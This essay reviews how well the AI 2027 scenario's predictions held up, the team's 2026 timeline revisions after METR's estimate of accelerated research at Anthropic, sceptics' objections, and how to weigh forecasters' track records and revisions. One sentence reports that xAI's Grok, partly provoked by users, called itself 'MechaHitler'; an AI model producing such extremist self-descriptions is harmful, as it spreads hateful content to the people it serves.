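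One category, uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software), scored only 17%. In an exchange at the newsletter Second Thoughts, the team explained that the score was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. In an invented example, a scenario has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year, but later evidence shows that it rose from 1.1 to 1.35. The increase was 0.25 instead of 0.3, so progress was at 83% of the predicted pace. Measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.3, however, uplift gained only 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17%. Both figures are fair, but the 17% mostly reflects how far behind the scenario uplift was at the start, rather than how fast it grew.

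The qualitative predictions are harder to grade. The authors credit themselves with predicting that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, and would struggle to find many users outside specialist work. They admit that their description of companies training models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. They also predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would not happen again unless users provoked them. xAI's chatbot Grok then began calling itself "MechaHitler", but because users had partly provoked it, the authors left the grade for that prediction open.

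Progress can be slower than in the scenario and still be as fast as its authors expected. At 75% of the predicted pace, the story would end around December 2028, which is within the year Kokotajlo gave as his median for AGI when he published it and well before Lifland's median of 2031.

### The forecasts of 2026

The team's forecasts first moved later and then much earlier. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. A significant part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all coding.

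In 2026 the medians for the automated coder moved back:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project gave its reasons in April. New models had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so it cut its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of what the data meant. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

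In November METR published its study of research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

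Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple way to get this number is to add 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1. The figure for all developers would give only 1.3. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until five months later.

Less than three months earlier, the team's own model had made this look unlikely. Even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's estimates, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. The team now thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Lifland gave only a 10% chance of even an automated coder by June 2027. The team members also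 give a 35 to 65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

How far one surprising measurement should change a reader's mind depends on the reader's starting estimate and on how often the method would produce such a figure by mistake. Suppose a reader starts with the model's 4%, and METR's methods would produce a figure this high 60% of the time when the acceleration is real. If they would also produce it 10% of the time when the acceleration isn't real, the chance that it is real rises to 20%. If they would produce it by mistake only 2% of the time, the chance rises to 56%. Most readers can't tell which error rate is closer to the truth, because so much of METR's evidence is secret. Lifland and colleagues themselves call the public evidence inadequate. A reader who thought the model was badly built, however, had no reason to start at 4%.

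The team used several methods to produce new dates, which range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from keeping only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate. This is reasonable to try, but it relies on the small fraction of runs that happened to fit after the rest had failed. The team looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

### Who still expects slower progress

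In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings at first but then had second thoughts. One objection is that METR studied only AI research, so its study contains no evidence on how easily AI will move from there to every other kind of work. Many people who expect slow progress think AI will struggle to do this, perhaps because data from other fields is hard to collect.

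Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration. If researchers become more productive, a sensible company will give them more computers to test their ideas. In one model, doubling the growth of this computing power would make progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

The third objection concerns how much faster AI would have to make each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Progress depends on both better methods and larger training runs, so doubling it through methods alone requires finding better methods about two to three times as fast. If experiments and people matter equally in finding them, the required speed-up is squared, so people must work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate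 to around ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls.

Tadepalli finds even a sevenfold speed-up implausible because it would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the models, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

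OpenAI's figure of 1.3 is a useful check on numbers that people may give too casually, but it isn't directly comparable to them. OpenAI asked researchers what they would sacrifice to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which was already helpful, so the figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. It also describes a different company.

Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind caught up after many people had stopped counting it as a leader. Its new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks, even though its own AI was supposedly less able to speed up its research. If AI assistance now decides who is ahead, it is hard to see how DeepMind did this.

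In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) is closer to the *AI 2027* team but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing like it existed by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can produce very different dates.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasters who expected slow progress have mostly done badly lately. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares various groups' predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

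The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by AI agents, that solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%.

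He also reports that in August 2025 he predicted AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast of METR's time horizon at 80% success was more accurate. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, which AI reached in April, while his estimate of six hours looks about right. His forecast of company revenue may turn out too high.

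Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. He couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. Low scores often double in each period, so a score that has gone from 2% to 4% may next reach 8% and then 16%, although it is natural to expect 6%.

He thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. That judgment depends on how you interpret their predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" meant before anyone could test it, and criticizes the company for making no predictions about the steps in between. Kokotajlo told Collier that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had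 been too optimistic about AGI arriving by now.

*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison, but it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the leading company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts in its 2022 tournament also tended to underestimate AI progress. According to Gizmodo, they expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

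But forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judges that, as of 2023, they had got the overall pace "just right". In a survey about 2025, forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half, but they expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, and the best model reached 81%. Epoch AI reviewed that survey and doesn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much because they overshot.

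Overconfidence may be a more general problem than underestimating AI progress. The AI researcher Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no outcome could fall within more than half of them.

### What a good record shows

People usually hear about a forecast because it came true. If 1,000 people write scenarios and each has a 1% chance of looking prophetic by luck, about ten will, and readers will hear only about those ten. Astral Codex Ten introduced *AI 2027* by saying of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "He got it all right", before listing some things he got wrong. The essay deserved attention, but few people outside the field would have heard of it if he had got most of it wrong.

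*AI 2027* is better evidence because almost a million people visited the site within weeks, before anyone could know how accurate it would be. If it had failed badly, the failure would have been widely known. A second success also raises the probability that a writer is skilled by more than the first. Suppose one in 100 scenario writers has real skill and a 50% chance of writing a scenario this good, while the rest have a 2% chance. One success raises the probability of skill from 1% to 20%, and a second raises it to 86% if the two are independent.

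The two scenarios aren't fully independent. Both expected fast progress, and progress has been fast. Someone who always expects AI to advance quickly would have forecast well in both periods without knowing much about how AI works, and might forecast badly if progress stalls. The dozens of forecasts in Todd's comparison aren't fully independent either, because the same underlying speed-up made nearly all of them too low.

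Skill at forecasting AI capabilities may also not carry over to other subjects. Nardo argues that people who forecast AI well mostly did it by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs and taking the results seriously even when they sounded like science fiction. That method can't predict whether the United States and China will negotiate, or whom the public will blame for lost jobs. *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI companies together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo thinks how AI turns out will increasingly depend on such questions, so a good record of forecasting capabilities will matter less.

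The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from two scenarios with overlapping authors. Still, the warning matters for arguments about catastrophe, which depend heavily on what governments and companies do. Even if Kokotajlo's record made you certain of Carlsmith's first premise, about what AI will be able to do, Carlsmith's overall estimate would rise only from 5% to about 8%, and a correct forecast of OpenAI's revenue is hardly evidence about the other five premises.

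When asked how much his forecasting record should change people's minds, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He points out that *AI 2027* forecasts fewer years ahead than his first essay did but covers more technological change, including an intelligence explosion.

### Should revisions make readers trust a forecaster less?

In well under two years, the *AI 2027* team has moved its dates by years in both directions. A forecaster who changed nothing after learning about several new models and a doubling of the pace at Anthropic would deserve less trust, though some readers will conclude from the changes that the team doesn't know what it's talking about.

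Predictable changes are more worrying. If readers can guess that the next revision will bring the date forward, the forecaster should have brought it forward already. Mowshowitz suspects that many people who moved their dates in November should have done so earlier, since AI companies had been describing their faster research for months. Tadepalli has the opposite worry, doubting that people respond to evidence of slower progress as strongly as they did to METR's report, which suggested faster progress.

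One rough test for whether a forecaster overreacts is to add up the squares of every change in their probability for a yes-or-no event, from the first forecast through the final jump to 0 or 100%. If the forecaster weighs new evidence correctly, this sum should average p(1 − p), where p is the first probability. For someone who starts at 50%, that is 0.25. Someone who has since moved by 20 points ten times has already reached 10 × 0.2², or 0.4, and is probably responding to noise.

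Nobody can run this test on the team's shifting medians. But the team also publishes full probability distributions, so readers could track the probability of one event, such as an automated coder arriving by the end of 2028, from one revision to the next. They would need more revisions than the team has made so far.

The team's recent history also shows that better reasoning doesn't always bring a better forecast. In December 2025 the team corrected an error in its model that had made AI speed up research too quickly, and lowered its estimates of that effect. If METR is right, the uncorrected model would have been closer to what happened next, but only by chance, so the correction would still have been justified.

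The drawback of frequent revision is that a forecaster who publishes new dates every few months can replace each forecast before it fails, so readers should keep the old forecasts and grade them all. The November forecast will be easy to grade. It will count against the team if, by January 2028, companies haven't deliberately slowed down and would still rather keep their best human researchers than their AIs, even if the team has revised the forecast by then.
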